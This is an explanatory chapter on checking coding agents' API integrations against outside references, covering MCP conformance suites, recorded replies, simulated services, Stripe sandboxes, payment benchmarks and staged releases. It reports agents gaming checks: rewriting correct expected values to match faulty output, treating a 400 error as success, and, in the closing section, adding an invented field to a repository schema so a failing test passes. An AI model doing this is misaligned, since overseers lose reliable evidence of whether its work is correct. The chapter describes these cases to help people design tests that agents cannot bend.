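When many teams implement the same specification, it makes sense to write the conformance tests once and share them. An agent building a new implementation can also use the shared suite as an external reference. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting AI models to tools, has such a suite. Most developers use MCP through a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol's messages, so a mistake in an SDK can affect every program built on it.

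The MCP specification is written in English, and Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* notes that every translation into code can introduce differences. Sometimes the tests arrived late and revealed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently. The project now requires tests before a change to the protocol's observable behaviour becomes final. If a test contradicts the specification, the test is wrong. A file has to list every "MUST" and "SHOULD" in the new text, each with a test or a reason for leaving it out, which makes gaps visible. The rule doesn't apply to features that became final earlier, so older requirements may still have no test.

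Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* ties each SDK's official rating to its conformance test results. Tier 1 SDKs must pass 100% of the applicable tests and Tier 2 SDKs at least 80%, while Tier 3 has no minimum. Experimental features and tests that are pending, skipped or in dispute don't count.

A single overall score would hide differences between server and client support. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, the PHP SDK passed all 67 server checks in an August 2026 audit but only 10 of 50 client checks. Of the 40 failures, 38 concerned OAuth, a standard way to authorise access. A developer could reasonably build a server with this SDK, but a client that has to log in with OAuth would probably have problems.

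A perfect score doesn't rule out faults either. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the official Python and TypeScript SDKs, both of which the Model Context Protocol blog lists in Tier 1. The versions they tested passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite and scored 96 and 94 on another. The researchers still found 13 requirements that the Python SDK didn't enforce and 19 that the TypeScript SDK didn't, and neither suite had caught any of these faults.

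Sun and colleagues found most of these gaps by comparing the protocol's schema with the SDKs' code, field by field. For example, the schema says that a setting called `costPriority` must be between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK accepted 1001. For 27 of the 32 gaps, a generated program reproduced the fault. For the other five, which concern rules about the order or context of messages, the evidence is a review of the code. The official suite instead exchanges messages with running programs, and Sun and colleagues note that a test's own SDK may refuse to create the invalid message that would expose the gap. Some gaps also appear in real services. With permission, the researchers sent two malformed web addresses to public MCP servers, and all 32 servers that completed the connection accepted both.

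Whether these are failures of conformance depends on the definition. Sun and colleagues count every constraint that the specification declares but the SDK doesn't enforce. Under Tretmans's definition, a program may do anything with an invalid message unless the specification says how it should react. An SDK that accepts 1001 might then conform, though rejecting it would be safer. An agent that relies on the SDK to catch its mistakes needs one that enforces the declared constraints.

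Even an SDK with no gaps wouldn't catch version B. Suppose the refund service offered its refunds through MCP. The protocol's schema for a tool call requires a string as the name and allows any object as `arguments`, so a call to a tool named `refund` with `"amount_cents": 2000` among its arguments is a valid MCP message. The protocol's conformance tests couldn't check the argument names, because each tool's provider chooses them.

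## Recorded traffic and simulated services

A recording of a real reply contains the field names the provider chose, so it can serve as an external reference even where no specification exists. A recording tool saves each request and reply while the client talks to the real service, and later tests reuse the saved replies. Recordings only cover requests that somebody has already made. A simulated service, a program that imitates the provider, can also answer new requests, but its answers may be wrong.

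### How record and replay works

VCR.py is a recording library for Python. A test of the refund client could use it like this:

```python
import vcr
import client

@vcr.use_cassette("refund.yaml")
def test_refunds_twenty_dollars():
    assert client.refund("pay_81", 2000) == "succeeded"
```

According to VCR.py's *Usage*, the first run sends the request to the real service and saves the exchange in the named file, called a cassette. (For a refund, this should happen on a test account.) Later runs don't need the network:

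1. The client makes its HTTP request as usual, and the library intercepts it.
2. The library looks in the cassette for a saved request that matches.
3. If there is one, the client gets the saved reply, with the headers and body that the service originally sent.
4. If there isn't, the library either stops the test with an error or contacts the real service, depending on its settings.

VCR.py's *Configuration* explains that, by default, the library treats two requests as matching if they have the same method and URL. It compares their bodies only if the developer configures it to.

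WireMock, a similar tool, runs as a separate server that forwards the client's requests to the real service and saves the replies. It does compare JSON bodies by default, but it ignores the order of lists and any extra fields, according to WireMock's *Record and Playback*.

### Invented fields in replies and requests

Suppose the agent had written a client that reads `reply.json()["refund_status"]`, when the real reply has only `status`. The agent's own mock would return a `refund_status`, so the test would pass. If the test used a recording of the real reply instead, the client would stop with an error on the first run and on every replay.

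In *Adversarial Programming*, Rodriguez recommends recorded replies after an AI assistant repeatedly invented fields and values for an API. The advice is to capture real replies, save them as test data, and never let the assistant write that data. The tests then pass a saved reply directly to the code that reads it, without making an HTTP request.

Saved replies can test how a client reads responses, but the article's main example is an invented value in a request. The assistant tried to sort a list by `priority`, which the API didn't support, and Rodriguez needed 20 minutes to trace the resulting 400 error to that value. A saved reply to another query wouldn't have helped, because the code that read replies was fine. To catch the error, the client has to send the request to the real service at least once, or somebody has to look up the value in the schema, which the article also advises.

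The test above passes for version B of the refund client even when the request is sent to the service. As in contract verification, the service ignores `amount_cents` and replies "succeeded", which is all the test checks. The cassette contains the wrong amount, so a check that the amount is 2000 would fail.

A cassette recorded with a correct client can be worse. Its saved reply says that the service refunded 2000. If version B later runs against this cassette with the default matching, it gets that same reply, so the test passes even with the added check. The reply no longer depends on what the client sent. This is how the five versions fare with the test as written:

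| Version | Cassette recorded with the faulty client | Cassette recorded earlier with a correct client |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fails at the import, unless the test mocks the package | Same |
| B | Passes | Passes by default; fails if bodies have to match |
| C | Passes | Passes by default; fails if bodies have to match |
| D | Passes, because the saved reply is "succeeded" | Same |
| E | Passes if the account has few refunds | Same |

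Matching on the body is therefore worth turning on for requests that move money, provided somebody other than the agent made the recording. WireMock's default would also reject version B if the saved request was for a partial refund, because the field `amount` is missing. But if the saved request was for a full refund, with only the payment's identifier in the body, version B would match because WireMock ignores the extra field `amount_cents`, as the real service happens to do.

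### Requests nobody recorded

VCR.py has four modes that determine what happens when a request isn't in the cassette:

| Mode | Saved request | New request |
|---|---|---|
| `once` (default) | Replays it | Records it if there is no cassette yet; otherwise raises an error |
| `new_episodes` | Replays it | Sends it to the service and records it |
| `none` | Replays it | Raises an error |
| `all` | Sends it again and records it | Sends it to the service and records it |

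The documentation recommends `none` for code that makes potentially dangerous requests. If an agent used `new_episodes` and turned on body matching, each different request body it tried while debugging could cause another refund.

It is usually best for an unrecorded request to cause an error, but this can make correct code fail. Suppose a developer fixes version E so that it requests the second page of refunds. That request has a different URL and isn't in the cassette, so the corrected client fails a test that the faulty one passed. The developer should then record again, using an account with more than ten refunds.

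State is also difficult to replay, because the list of refunds should change after a refund. WireMock saves repeated identical requests as a series and replays the replies in their original order, then keeps returning the last one. This works as long as the client makes the same calls in the same order. If a client requests the list twice without sending a refund in between, the second reply still includes the recorded refund.

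### Recordings that age

Recordings also go out of date. Martin Fowler's *Self Initializing Fake* (2009) compares a mock that replays them to a cache whose contents never expire. Old data is often fine because a test needs the same answer every time, but it becomes a problem when the provider changes the format of its replies.

The article describes a team that ran the early stages of its build against saved replies and the last and slowest stage against the service itself. A separate set of tests made the same calls to the real service and checked that it still returned the saved values. Before matching calls to saved replies, the team also had to remove URL parameters that changed with each call but didn't affect the result.

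Exact comparison isn't practical when the data changes, and Fowler's later article *Contract Test* suggests comparing only the format. This would catch a renamed field in the refund service's reply, but not a service that used to return "succeeded" immediately and now returns "pending" first, since both values are strings.

### How MIRAGE simulates a service

Recordings of normal traffic contain few of the errors and unusual cases that tests should cover. Zhang (2026), in *MIRAGE*, proposes having a language model answer each request as it arrives. The model, Claude Sonnet in the main experiment, starts with a prompt containing some combination of the provider's source code, the client's source code, and a summary of past traffic. For each request, it receives the method, URL, body and some headers, and writes a status code and a reply. It also receives up to 20 earlier exchanges, so it can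 track, for example, the contents of a shopping cart.

Zhang tested this on 14 pairs of a client and a provider, with 110 test scenarios in all. The services came from three systems. Two are well-known demonstration shops, Google's Online Boutique and Weaveworks' Sock Shop, with their services rewritten in Python. The third was new and unpublished, so the model couldn't have seen its code in training. Each scenario is a short series of requests, which the test harness sent to both the real service and the simulator. It then compared the replies in two ways:

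- **Structural fidelity** requires the same status codes and the same fields, nesting and types.
- **Value fidelity** also requires the right values, such as the correct error message or converted price. Timestamps and generated identifiers may differ.

Fixed rules settled most of the value comparisons. Two other language models judged the unclear ones, and a person decided when they disagreed. The paper describes both judges as coming from a different model family than the simulator, but one of them, Claude Opus, is from the same family. This overlap hardly affects the main result, because only 24 of the 304 passing runs with source code depended on the two judges.

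| Method | Structure correct | Values also correct |
|---|---|---|
| Record and replay | 11% | 0% |
| Rules mined from past traffic | 13% | 1% |
| Recorded replies, adapted to each request | 37% | 7% |
| MIRAGE without the provider's source code | 33% | 18% |
| The same, plus one example reply per endpoint | 77% | 40% |
| MIRAGE with the provider's source code | 99% | 93% |

(The row with example replies pools all 110 scenarios, while the others average the results for the 14 pairs.)

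Sock Shop's payment service declines any charge above $100. In one scenario, a test sent a charge of $100.01, and the real service returned `"authorised": false`. Record and replay returned an approval because the recorded traffic contained no declined payments. MIRAGE found the $100 limit in the service's source code and declined the charge.

### Why the replay result is too low

The 0% for record and replay is partly due to the set-up. For Online Boutique and Sock Shop, the recorded traffic was monitoring data with the method, path and status code of each request, but no response bodies. Replay therefore had to return a placeholder, which was bound to fail a comparison of values. VCR.py cassettes contain response bodies, so the figure doesn't apply to them.

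Zhang acknowledges the problem and includes a stronger baseline, the third row of the table. This method finds the most similar recorded request and copies details of the new request into the saved reply. Even with a library of real response bodies from successful requests, it got the values right in only 7% of scenarios.

That figure is fairer, but it also depends on the choice of scenarios. The scenarios deliberately emphasise errors and edge cases, while the recorded traffic is mostly normal use, so any kind of replay is likely to score low. Zhang didn't test whether a larger set of recordings with bodies would do better. The results support the narrower claim that replay can't produce a declined payment if nobody has recorded one.

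### Simulating a service without its source code

A team that builds a client for an outside vendor normally can't get the vendor's source code, so the 93% result mostly applies to services within the same organisation. For a vendor's API, the relevant results are the 18% without source code and the 40% with example replies.

A stronger model doesn't make up for the missing source code. Zhang retried 90 scenarios in which the simulator had failed without the code, using Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, and together these models fixed 11. Giving the original model one example reply per endpoint corrected the structure of the simulated replies in 56 of the remaining 79. The examples had their changeable values removed, so they mainly showed which fields a reply contains. Capturing a few real replies is therefore a good first step in simulating an outside service.

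The 18% could be too low for a documented service, because the simulator had no API documentation, which most vendors publish. It could also be too high for an obscure one. On the unpublished system, the simulator got the values right in only 8% of scenarios without the source code, compared with 33% on Online Boutique. Zhang attributes such differences to how much of a service's behaviour is visible from outside.

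This mode has a more serious problem when used to check an agent's work. Without the provider's code, the simulator relies mainly on the client's code. In the experiment, that code was useful evidence about the provider because the clients were correct. But if the client is version B, the model reads `amount_cents` in its code and will probably simulate a service that accepts that field. The test would then compare the agent's guess with itself, as a hand-written mock does. Real example replies reduce this risk for fields in replies but not for fields in requests.

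When MIRAGE has the source code of the services it simulates, it seems good enough for many integration tests. In eight end-to-end tests of an ordering service, the client passed or failed the same way with the simulator as with the real services. A full run over all 14 providers costs about $2 with Claude Sonnet. Each request takes about 1.5 to 3 seconds, which is too slow for unit tests but acceptable for a smaller set of tests run before a release.

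### Varying the replies within a specification

A simulator can also be useful without predicting what the real service would reply. MockMaster, the system by Asif and colleagues that generates mocks from a specification, produces a range of replies that the specification allows:

1. It intercepts a call from the application under test and builds possible replies much as TECTON builds requests, by combining values that a language model suggests for each part.
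2. In a separate step, the model suggests error replies, such as a timeout or a failed login.
3. Whenever the application makes the call, MockMaster picks one of the replies at random.

MockMaster runs each test input three times, with the probability of an error reply set to 10%, 30% and 50%. The paper's running example is a shop that rents out beach equipment. Its program checks the weather forecast for storms and strong winds, but not for high surf. A final safety check stops the program if the forecast contains anything other than sun or clouds. The fault appears only on a calm, sunny day with high surf, which might not occur for months. MockMaster can generate that forecast immediately because "high surf" is on the specification's list of conditions.

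On ten Java applications, Asif and colleagues found 119 distinct server errors with MockMaster, compared with 60 when the same kind of test generator used the applications' own mocks or live services. They confirmed by hand that each error was a real bug. Injected failures accounted for 65 of the 119. The other 54 appeared with unusual but successful replies alone, so a team that only simulates outages would miss many of them. In six of the applications, the only mocked dependency was a database. In the four that also called web APIs, the number of errors found rose from 12 to 34 with MockMaster.

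These are all faults in how an application handles replies, not evidence of how the provider behaves. MockMaster never contacts the provider, and some of its replies may never occur in practice. It can generate a forecast with a low of 82 degrees and a high of 70, because the specification doesn't rule this out. The researchers argue that a crash on any permitted reply is a real defect, since a future version of the service might send it. This is convincing for a documented status such as "pending", but less so for a low above the high, which is permitted only because the specification can't express the rule. If the specification omitted "pending", nothing would lead MockMaster to generate it.

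#### Faults D and E

Version D, which treats "pending" as a finished refund, is a good candidate for this method. If the mock's successful replies contain the three statuses equally often, a single test has about a 55% chance of getting "pending" at least once in its three runs, and five such tests together have about a 98% chance.

However, the experiment counted only server errors, and version D doesn't crash. It closes the case and tells the customer the money has gone out. To catch this, the test must also assert that the case stays open unless the status is "succeeded". An agent that believes "pending" means finished is unlikely to write that assertion, so it has to come from the shop's requirements or the service's documentation.

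**Version E**, which reads only the first page of earlier refunds, would soon receive a list with `has_more` set to true. It ignores the flag and sends the refund, again without crashing. A simple assertion can catch this by checking that the client never sends a refund when the last list it received had `has_more` set to true. The mock doesn't need a realistic second page.

Checking directly for a double refund is harder, because the pages would have to be consistent with each other and with the refunds the client has sent. MockMaster fills in each reply separately, and Asif and colleagues leave related replies to future work. MockMaster also wouldn't help with versions B and C, because their faults are in the request.

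### Simulated services checked against real accounts

A conventional simulator with its own database can keep its replies consistent. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, built five of these, for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. They use them to test agents that do office work, where a mistake on a real account might delete somebody's email. They checked the simulators in four steps:

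1. They used real accounts to capture pairs of requests and replies.
2. They compared each simulator's replies with the captured ones at every level of nesting. The comparison covered the fields present, the types of their values, the form of empty lists, and the side effects of calls that change something.
3. They turned these comparisons into automated conformance tests.
4. They kept a list of which endpoints had an implementation, a captured reply and a test.

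They also kept a log of every surprising behaviour of the real services, which they call quirks:

| Service | Endpoints simulated | Captured exchanges | Conformance tests | Quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 62 of 67 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
| Calendar | 38 of 38 | 31 | 24 | 13 |
| Docs | 3 of 3 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Drive | 41 of 57 | 42 | 89 | 9 |
| Slack | 45 of 83 | 57 | 161 | 15 |

The comparison revealed 11 recurring kinds of mistake in the simulators. In the most common one, a call that changes something returned the complete object, while the real service returns only a few fields. A client that read one of the fields the real service omits would work in the test and fail in production. The simulators also returned some empty fields as null where the real service leaves them out, and fixed values for fields it calculates.

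The last of these could easily hide version E. If a simulated refund service always returned `has_more` as false, its replies would have the right structure, and the client would never appear to miss a page.

Li and colleagues say they fixed all 11 kinds of mistake but left two differences in place. The calendar simulator always includes certain fields about an event's creator and organiser that the real service sometimes omits, though none of their scoring depends on these fields. The Docs simulator has its own endpoints for comments and permissions, which Google provides through Drive. This second difference matters more for integrations, because a client developed against the simulator could call endpoints that don't exist in the real service.

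This is a much more careful check than most mocks get, and a team could copy the method for its own simulator. As evidence of fidelity, it has two main weaknesses. The conformance tests compare structure, and MIRAGE's results without source code show that a simulator can get the structure right nearly twice as often as the values. The researchers also used the captured exchanges to correct the simulators, and they don't report how well the corrected versions match a fresh set. They captured or refreshed all the replies within two weeks of their experiments in March 2026, so the recordings were recent.

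A simulator with a database also lets a test check how much the refund client refunded. Li and colleagues score an agent by comparing the database before and after a task, without relying on what the agent reports. In the same way, a test could read the total refunded from a simulated refund service's database and compare it with the shop's order. Like the earlier rule about the refunded total, this comparison exposes versions B and C. It works even if the client keeps only the status from the reply, provided the simulator ignores unknown fields and counts in cents, as the real service does.

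### StrongDM's cloned services

StrongDM, which makes software for managing access to other systems, had coding agents build simulated services. McCarthy (2026), its chief technology officer, describes a team that forbids people to write or review code, so its tests, which include scenarios kept apart from the code, have to replace human review. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes clones of six services: the login manager Okta, the task tracker Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The company runs thousands of scenarios an hour on the clones, which the real services' rate limits wouldn't allow, and tests failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause on a live service.

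Willison (2026) visited the team and gives more detail in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*. As Willison understood it, the agents received a service's complete public documentation and built an imitation of its API as a single program. Jay Taylor, who created the clones, added that the team used popular public client libraries for each service as a target, aiming for all of them to work unchanged with the clone.

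Existing libraries are a sensible external reference for checking a clone of a service, because the agents didn't write them and many other programs depend on them. If a library can't read a reply from the clone, the clone is probably wrong. But a library mostly checks that messages have the right form, so a refund library would still work with a clone that refunded the wrong amount.

The stronger part of the method is the comparison with the live services. StrongDM says it checked the clones against them "until we stop finding behavioral differences". The strength of this evidence depends on how many requests the team compared, which endpoints and errors they covered, and whether the comparison included values as well as structure. StrongDM's description omits these details. It also doesn't list the differences the team found or the features the clones leave out, or mention whether anyone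 repeats the comparison when a service changes.

The software that Willison lists as released is a specification for a coding agent and a database for storing conversations. It doesn't include the clones, so outsiders can't run the comparison. The team's account shows that agents can quickly build working imitations of large services, since three people had half a dozen within about three months, but it doesn't establish how closely the imitations match the real services.

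It also matters whether any remaining errors make a clone stricter or more lenient than the real service. If a clone of the refund service wrongly rejected unknown fields, the error would be helpful because version B would fail its tests. But if the clone treated `amount_cents` as another name for `amount`, it would refund exactly $20, and version B would pass every scenario. An agent that had seen the client's code could easily build this second clone, and comparing it with the live service would reveal the error only if someone sent `amount_cents` to both.

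## Running the integration against the real service

The most direct check is to run the agent's client against the real provider, then look in the provider's own records to see what the client did. Many providers offer a test mode for this, which uses the same API but moves no real money.

### Reading back the refund

Stripe calls its test environments sandboxes. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, the API key alone determines whether a request reaches a sandbox or moves real money. Test card numbers replace real cards, and requests create simulated payments and refunds that the client can retrieve later. In the talk *Advancing developer craft*, Stripe product leaders Bu and Rajpurkar add that sandbox requests reach Stripe's actual infrastructure. They also show an agent creating a sandbox before anyone has signed up for an account, so there is little reason to skip this check with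 Stripe.

A test of the refund client could look like this, where `payment` is a $100 payment on the test account:

```python
def test_twenty_dollar_refund(payment):
    shop.refund_order(payment, "20.00")
    found = [r for r in all_refunds() if r["payment"] == payment]
    assert [r["amount"] for r in found] == [2000]
```

`refund_order` is the shop's own function, which calls the agent's client. `all_refunds` fetches every page of refunds directly from the service. The test ignores whatever the client returns. Version A stops at the missing package, and the other four report success:

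| Version | Test data it needs | Client's report | Provider's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A $100 payment | Refund succeeded | 10,000 cents refunded |
| C | A $100 payment | Refund succeeded | 20 cents refunded |
| D | A payment whose refund stays pending | Refund finished | Status "pending" |
| E | An earlier refund for this payment, then ten for other payments | Refund succeeded | Two refunds for one payment |

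To catch version D, the test also has to compare the refund's status with the shop's case, which should still be open. Like a contract test, this check works only if the provider can keep a test refund pending. Stripe can simulate disputes and failed payouts, for example, but the simulations it supports vary by product.

For version B, the test has to check the amount. In Stripe's list of expected results, a partly refunded charge has the same "Refunded" label in the dashboard as a fully refunded one, and both refunds have the status "succeeded".

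Stripe also warns against using its search function to verify a recent change, because new objects may take a while to appear in the results. An agent that searches for its refund, doesn't find it and sends the request again could pay the customer twice. The agent should instead retrieve the refund by the identifier in the original reply, or use the list endpoint.

Reading back the record doesn't expose the error in version C if the same agent also creates the test payment. The agent believes that amounts are in dollars, so it enters 100 for a $100 payment, and the provider records 100 cents. The agent then refunds 20 and expects to find 20, which matches the provider's record. Somebody who knows the unit has to set the amounts, or at least look at the payment in the provider's dashboard, where $1.00 instead of $100.00 would stand out.

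A test can miss the fault in Version E in a similar way. The duplicate is the newest refund, so it appears on page one while the original stays on page two. If the test also reads only page one, it finds exactly one refund for the payment and passes. The test should create its own eleven refunds, too, because a test that relies on old data will stop exposing the fault when somebody empties the test account.

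### Stripe's benchmark and later results

In March 2026, Stripe published a benchmark that applies this method to coding agents. *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, by Liang and Ho, describes 11 environments, each with a codebase, databases, scripts and test API keys. Some tasks involve only the server, such as moving to a new version of Stripe's API. Others also include a web page where the agent must complete a purchase. A third group, called gym problem sets, tests the agent on one Stripe product at a time. The agents had a terminal, a browser and a tool for searching Stripe's documentation.

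Most of the graders were fixed tests that ran the finished software through API calls, its web pages, or both. Some also inspected the objects the agent's work had created in Stripe. For example, after an agent paid on a checkout page, the grader could look for a matching successful checkout session in the test account.

Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four full-stack tasks, and GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two gym sets. The models found the full-stack tasks easier than the Stripe team had expected. In one gym set, agents had to work out the API calls behind 20 ready-made checkout pages, and they got over 80% of the parameters right. One agent realized that a drop-down menu might contain hidden options and opened it to find them.

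Liang and Ho write that a mostly correct integration is a failure when it handles payments. By that standard, an average score of 92% is hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many runs produced a fully correct integration. Four tasks and two sets are also very few.

Both models are now old, and Stripe doesn't seem to have published scores for newer ones. The nearest substitute is *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), in which models build whole web applications. It gave 16 models access to Stripe in test mode and a local email server, which some of the applications needed. GPT-5.3-Codex, the best model at the time, passed 71% of the checks on applications without outside services, but 30% on those that needed both email and payments. The average across all 16 models fell from 34% to 13%. Only seven applications in the test set needed both services, and they may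 have been harder for other reasons.

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 83.5% overall by December 3, 2026. This version requires every step of a check to succeed, whereas 90% used to be enough. Vals AI gives no separate score for applications with payments, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed. The benchmark also grades what a browser agent sees on the screen, not what is in the Stripe account, so an application that displayed "$20 refunded" after refunding $100 could pass.

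Tran and colleagues also found that models that used the browser more while building, mostly to test their own work, scored higher (a correlation of 0.72). Stronger models may test more, so this doesn't establish that testing caused the better scores.

Ying, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Alipay-PIBench*, provide better evidence on payments. They gave six models 18 tasks based on products of Alipay, a large Chinese payment company. With Alipay's own guidance for agents loaded, Claude Opus 4.8 met 91% of the requirements and the weakest model met 69%. Different kinds of checks gave very different results:

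| Tasks | Type of check | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Add basic payments | Inspecting the source code | 93% |
| Add basic payments | Running the parts together | 73% |
| Make existing payments safer | Running the application from end to end | 97% |
| Make existing payments safer | A language model's review against payment requirements | 61% |

The checks cover different requirements, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But code can contain all the expected calls and still not work, and even a payment flow that works can lack safeguards, such as one against a notification that arrives twice. Alipay's researchers had to use mocks instead of the sandbox for products it didn't support and for rare states they couldn't reliably trigger, which is where a fault like D would appear.

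Three Claude models scored 100% in the October 2026 results of the *LLM benchmark* from Paddle, which handles payments for software companies. These scores warrant caution because the graders don't run the code. They search each answer for expected text and have a language model judge the rest. This can still catch some faults. Somebody at Paddle knows which unit the service expects, so one criterion requires ten dollars to appear as "1000" and not "10.00", which would expose version C.

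### What an error from the service proves

An explicit error from a real service often helps an agent correct its code. Stripe's *You can't whisper at an AI agent* describes adding warnings to API replies when an agent used an outdated parameter. The agents took the data and ignored the warnings. When an outdated request produced an explicit error, the agents reliably identified the problem and corrected the request. If the refund client's service rejected `amount_cents`, an agent would probably fix version B within minutes. The fictional service accepts it, so the agent gets no error to respond to.

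Agents can also misread errors. In some of the benchmark's tasks, an agent had to upgrade Stripe's software library without changing what the shop's server did. Some agents tested the upgrade by sending requests with made-up customer IDs. Stripe returned a 400 error, which the agents took as success. Liang and Ho quote one agent that wrote "Good, the endpoint is working" because it had received a proper error message.

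The agent did contact the real service, and the error shows that the server was running and its request had reached Stripe. It shows almost nothing about whether the upgrade had preserved the server's behaviour. Bayes' rule makes the reason precise:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | correct client) / P(result | faulty client)

If somebody tests the refund client with a payment that doesn't exist, the correct client gets an error, and so do versions B and C. The error is equally likely whether or not the client is correct, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds stay the same. If they use a real test payment and check the provider's record, the correct client produces a refund of 2,000 cents nearly every time, while B and C never do, so finding that refund is strong evidence that the client is correct.

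The test's author should write down the expected result before the run, since an agent that sees the result first can find a reason to accept it. In the engineering trials described earlier, agents sometimes rewrote correct expected values to match faulty output. The test must also fail when the client is faulty, which the author can easily check by renaming the field in a copy of the client and rerunning the test. A 400 can be the right result when the test checks that the service refuses a request, such as a refund larger than the payment. That test should check for the specific error and include a valid request that succeeds.

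The more successful agents in Stripe's benchmark wrote scripts to create test data and used that data to check their work. Others failed for reasons unrelated to their code. One agent accidentally moved the browser's focus away from a checkout form while filling it in, so its typing had no effect. Refreshing the page would have fixed this, but the agent gave up. Such failures at least don't let a faulty integration through.

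Running an integration against the real service also exposes invented details that look plausible. Stripe's *Using AI agents to build Stripe-Salesforce integrations faster* describes an integration that Claude Code built between Stripe and the sales software Salesforce. The integration used wrong field names, relied on a custom field that didn't exist, and stopped with an error on deployment because it called Stripe at a point where Salesforce doesn't allow it. Getting it to work took five more rounds over a couple of hours.

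### Where test mode differs from production

A client that passes in test mode can still fail with real customers, and one reason is that they can have far more data. Suppose somebody corrects version E so that it reads every page of earlier refunds before each new one. This takes two requests on a test account with eleven refunds, but 5,000 for a shop with 50,000.

Rate limits make this worse, and they often differ between the sandbox and production. Banxa, which sells cryptocurrency, allows 120 requests a minute for each merchant account in its sandbox. In production it allows 500 a minute for each IP address, with all endpoints counted together. If the refund service had the same production limit, the corrected client would need ten minutes to check for a duplicate. Keeping a record of refunds in the shop's own database would be better.

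Running a heavy load in test mode isn't a good way to discover this. Stripe advises against it, as does the payment company Checkout.com in *Can I use the sandbox environment for load testing?*, because the sandbox has lower limits. Checkout.com suggests simulating the requests with a realistic delay instead.

Permissions also differ between sandboxes and production. Depending on its settings, a Stripe sandbox can make every developer on the team an administrator, so an action that works there may fail for the same person in production. Paddle requires approval of the shop's website in production but not in its sandbox. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, skips compliance checks in its sandbox, so a test there can't show whether a real transaction would fail them. According to InfoQ's *Stripe Benchmark Shows AI Agents Build Integrations but Struggle with Validation*, practitioners complain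 that agent evaluations often omit permission errors and retries. A team can test retries by cutting the connection just after the client sends a refund request, letting the client try again, and counting the refunds on the test account.

Timing is harder to reproduce because no bank takes part in a sandbox refund. A test can't show how long real refunds stay pending or how often they fail. Stripe also doesn't email customers from a sandbox by default, so a test of version D could miss a premature message if the shop relies on Stripe to send it.

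In Stripe's older test mode, which still exists alongside the newer sandboxes, changing a setting in the dashboard may also change it for real payments. An agent with dashboard access is safer in a sandbox, which keeps its settings separate.

### Staged release and monitoring

Some faults appear only with real customers. In a staged release, the new client first handles a small share of real refunds, and the team increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Stripe's terms prohibit testing in live mode with real payment details, so these must be refunds that customers requested.

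The team can compare the same records as in the sandbox test. If it adds up the refunds for each payment every day and compares the total with what the shop approved, it will find versions B, C and E. To find D, it can look for closed cases whose refund is still pending or has failed. Some harm will already have occurred by then. If the first stage handles 50 refunds like the one in the example, version B loses the shop $4,000, and the shop has to ask customers to return the money. Version C is easier to repair because the shop can send each customer the missing $19.80.

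A limit on the provider's side can reduce the damage. Bu and Rajpurkar demonstrate a Stripe rule that requires a person to approve any refund above $100, whether an agent or a human requests it. The rule blocked an agent's $250 refund. Version B's refund of exactly $100 would get through. A $50 limit would stop it, but then somebody would have to approve every legitimate refund above $50.

A staged release can only reveal faults that occur during the stage. Suppose one refund in 500 stays pending and then fails. A first stage of 100 refunds has an 18% chance of including such a case (1 − 0.998^100 ≈ 0.18). Raising the chance to 95% would take about 1,500 refunds, and the team would still have to wait for the pending refund to fail.

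An outage at Google Cloud in June 2025 shows that this can happen to a very careful organisation. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), the company had added a feature to a system that enforces usage limits, releasing the feature region by region. The faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. Then a new policy with blank fields spread around the world within seconds. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) notes that this was two weeks after the release. Google's report also says that the new code had no feature flag, a switch that lets a team turn code on for a few users at a time. A flag would have helped only if the policy change had reached those few users first.

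Monitoring has to continue after the release, and error logs aren't enough. Stripe's *Reading the signals*, a 2026 article by an adviser who reviews integrations for large customers, describes five problems in live integrations that ran without errors but didn't do what the business wanted. One company appeared to have only 43% of its payments approved, when the true figure was above 90%. Its software kept retrying cards that could never succeed, such as expired ones, and each attempt counted as another refusal. Another integration reserved the customer's money before it created the order, so a customer who closed the browser tab between the two steps had money on hold and no order. In a third, some payments took a day or two to complete, and the shop refunded them as failures even though the money was on its way.

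These are one adviser's cases, and the article doesn't say how common they are or how many involved code written by agents. But they resemble version D, where every message is valid and the shop draws the wrong conclusion from it. The adviser recommends turning each problem into an automatic check that runs on every build, for example that software must never retry an expired card.

The sample rules are weaker than their descriptions. The rule that reserved money must correspond to an order only checks that the payment includes an order number. An agent could satisfy it with the number of an order that doesn't exist, so the check should look up the order in the shop's database. The rule for slow payments only checks that the software subscribes to the provider's notifications about them. Version D could subscribe to every notification about its refunds and still close the case while the money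 was still pending.

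## Who writes the reference and who can change it

The checks in the previous sections compare the agent's work with a reference the agent didn't write. But an agent with access to the whole repository can usually change the reference too. Schemas, contracts and recordings are text files, often in the same folders as the client, and a simulated service is just code. If the agent writes or edits one of them, the check again measures only whether the agent's work is consistent with itself, although the test report looks the same.

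### How `amount_cents` gets into the schema

Suppose the shop keeps a copy of the refund service's schema in its repository, and a test compares each of the client's requests with it. The schema forbids unlisted fields, although the service itself ignores them. The test therefore rejects version B, which sends `amount_cents` instead of `amount`. The agent can make the test pass by renaming the field in the client, or by adding a line to the schema:

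```yaml
RefundRequest:
  type: object
  required: [payment]
  additionalProperties: false
  properties:
    payment: {type: string}
    amount: {type: integer}
    amount_cents: {type: integer}   # the agent's addition
```

With the extra line, version B passes and the service still refunds $100 instead of $20. In the commit history, "update refund schema" looks like routine maintenance. Mocks generated from the file will now accept `amount_cents`, and the next agent that reads the file will find the field documented.

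The agent isn't necessarily cheating. Official schemas do leave out real fields and endpoints, so it's reasonable to suspect that this one is out of date. But nothing in the repository can confirm that, so somebody has to check the provider's documentation or the service itself.

Other references can become the agent's own work in similar ways:

| Reference | Inferred from the client | Written from memory | Edited after a failure |
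|---|---|---|---|
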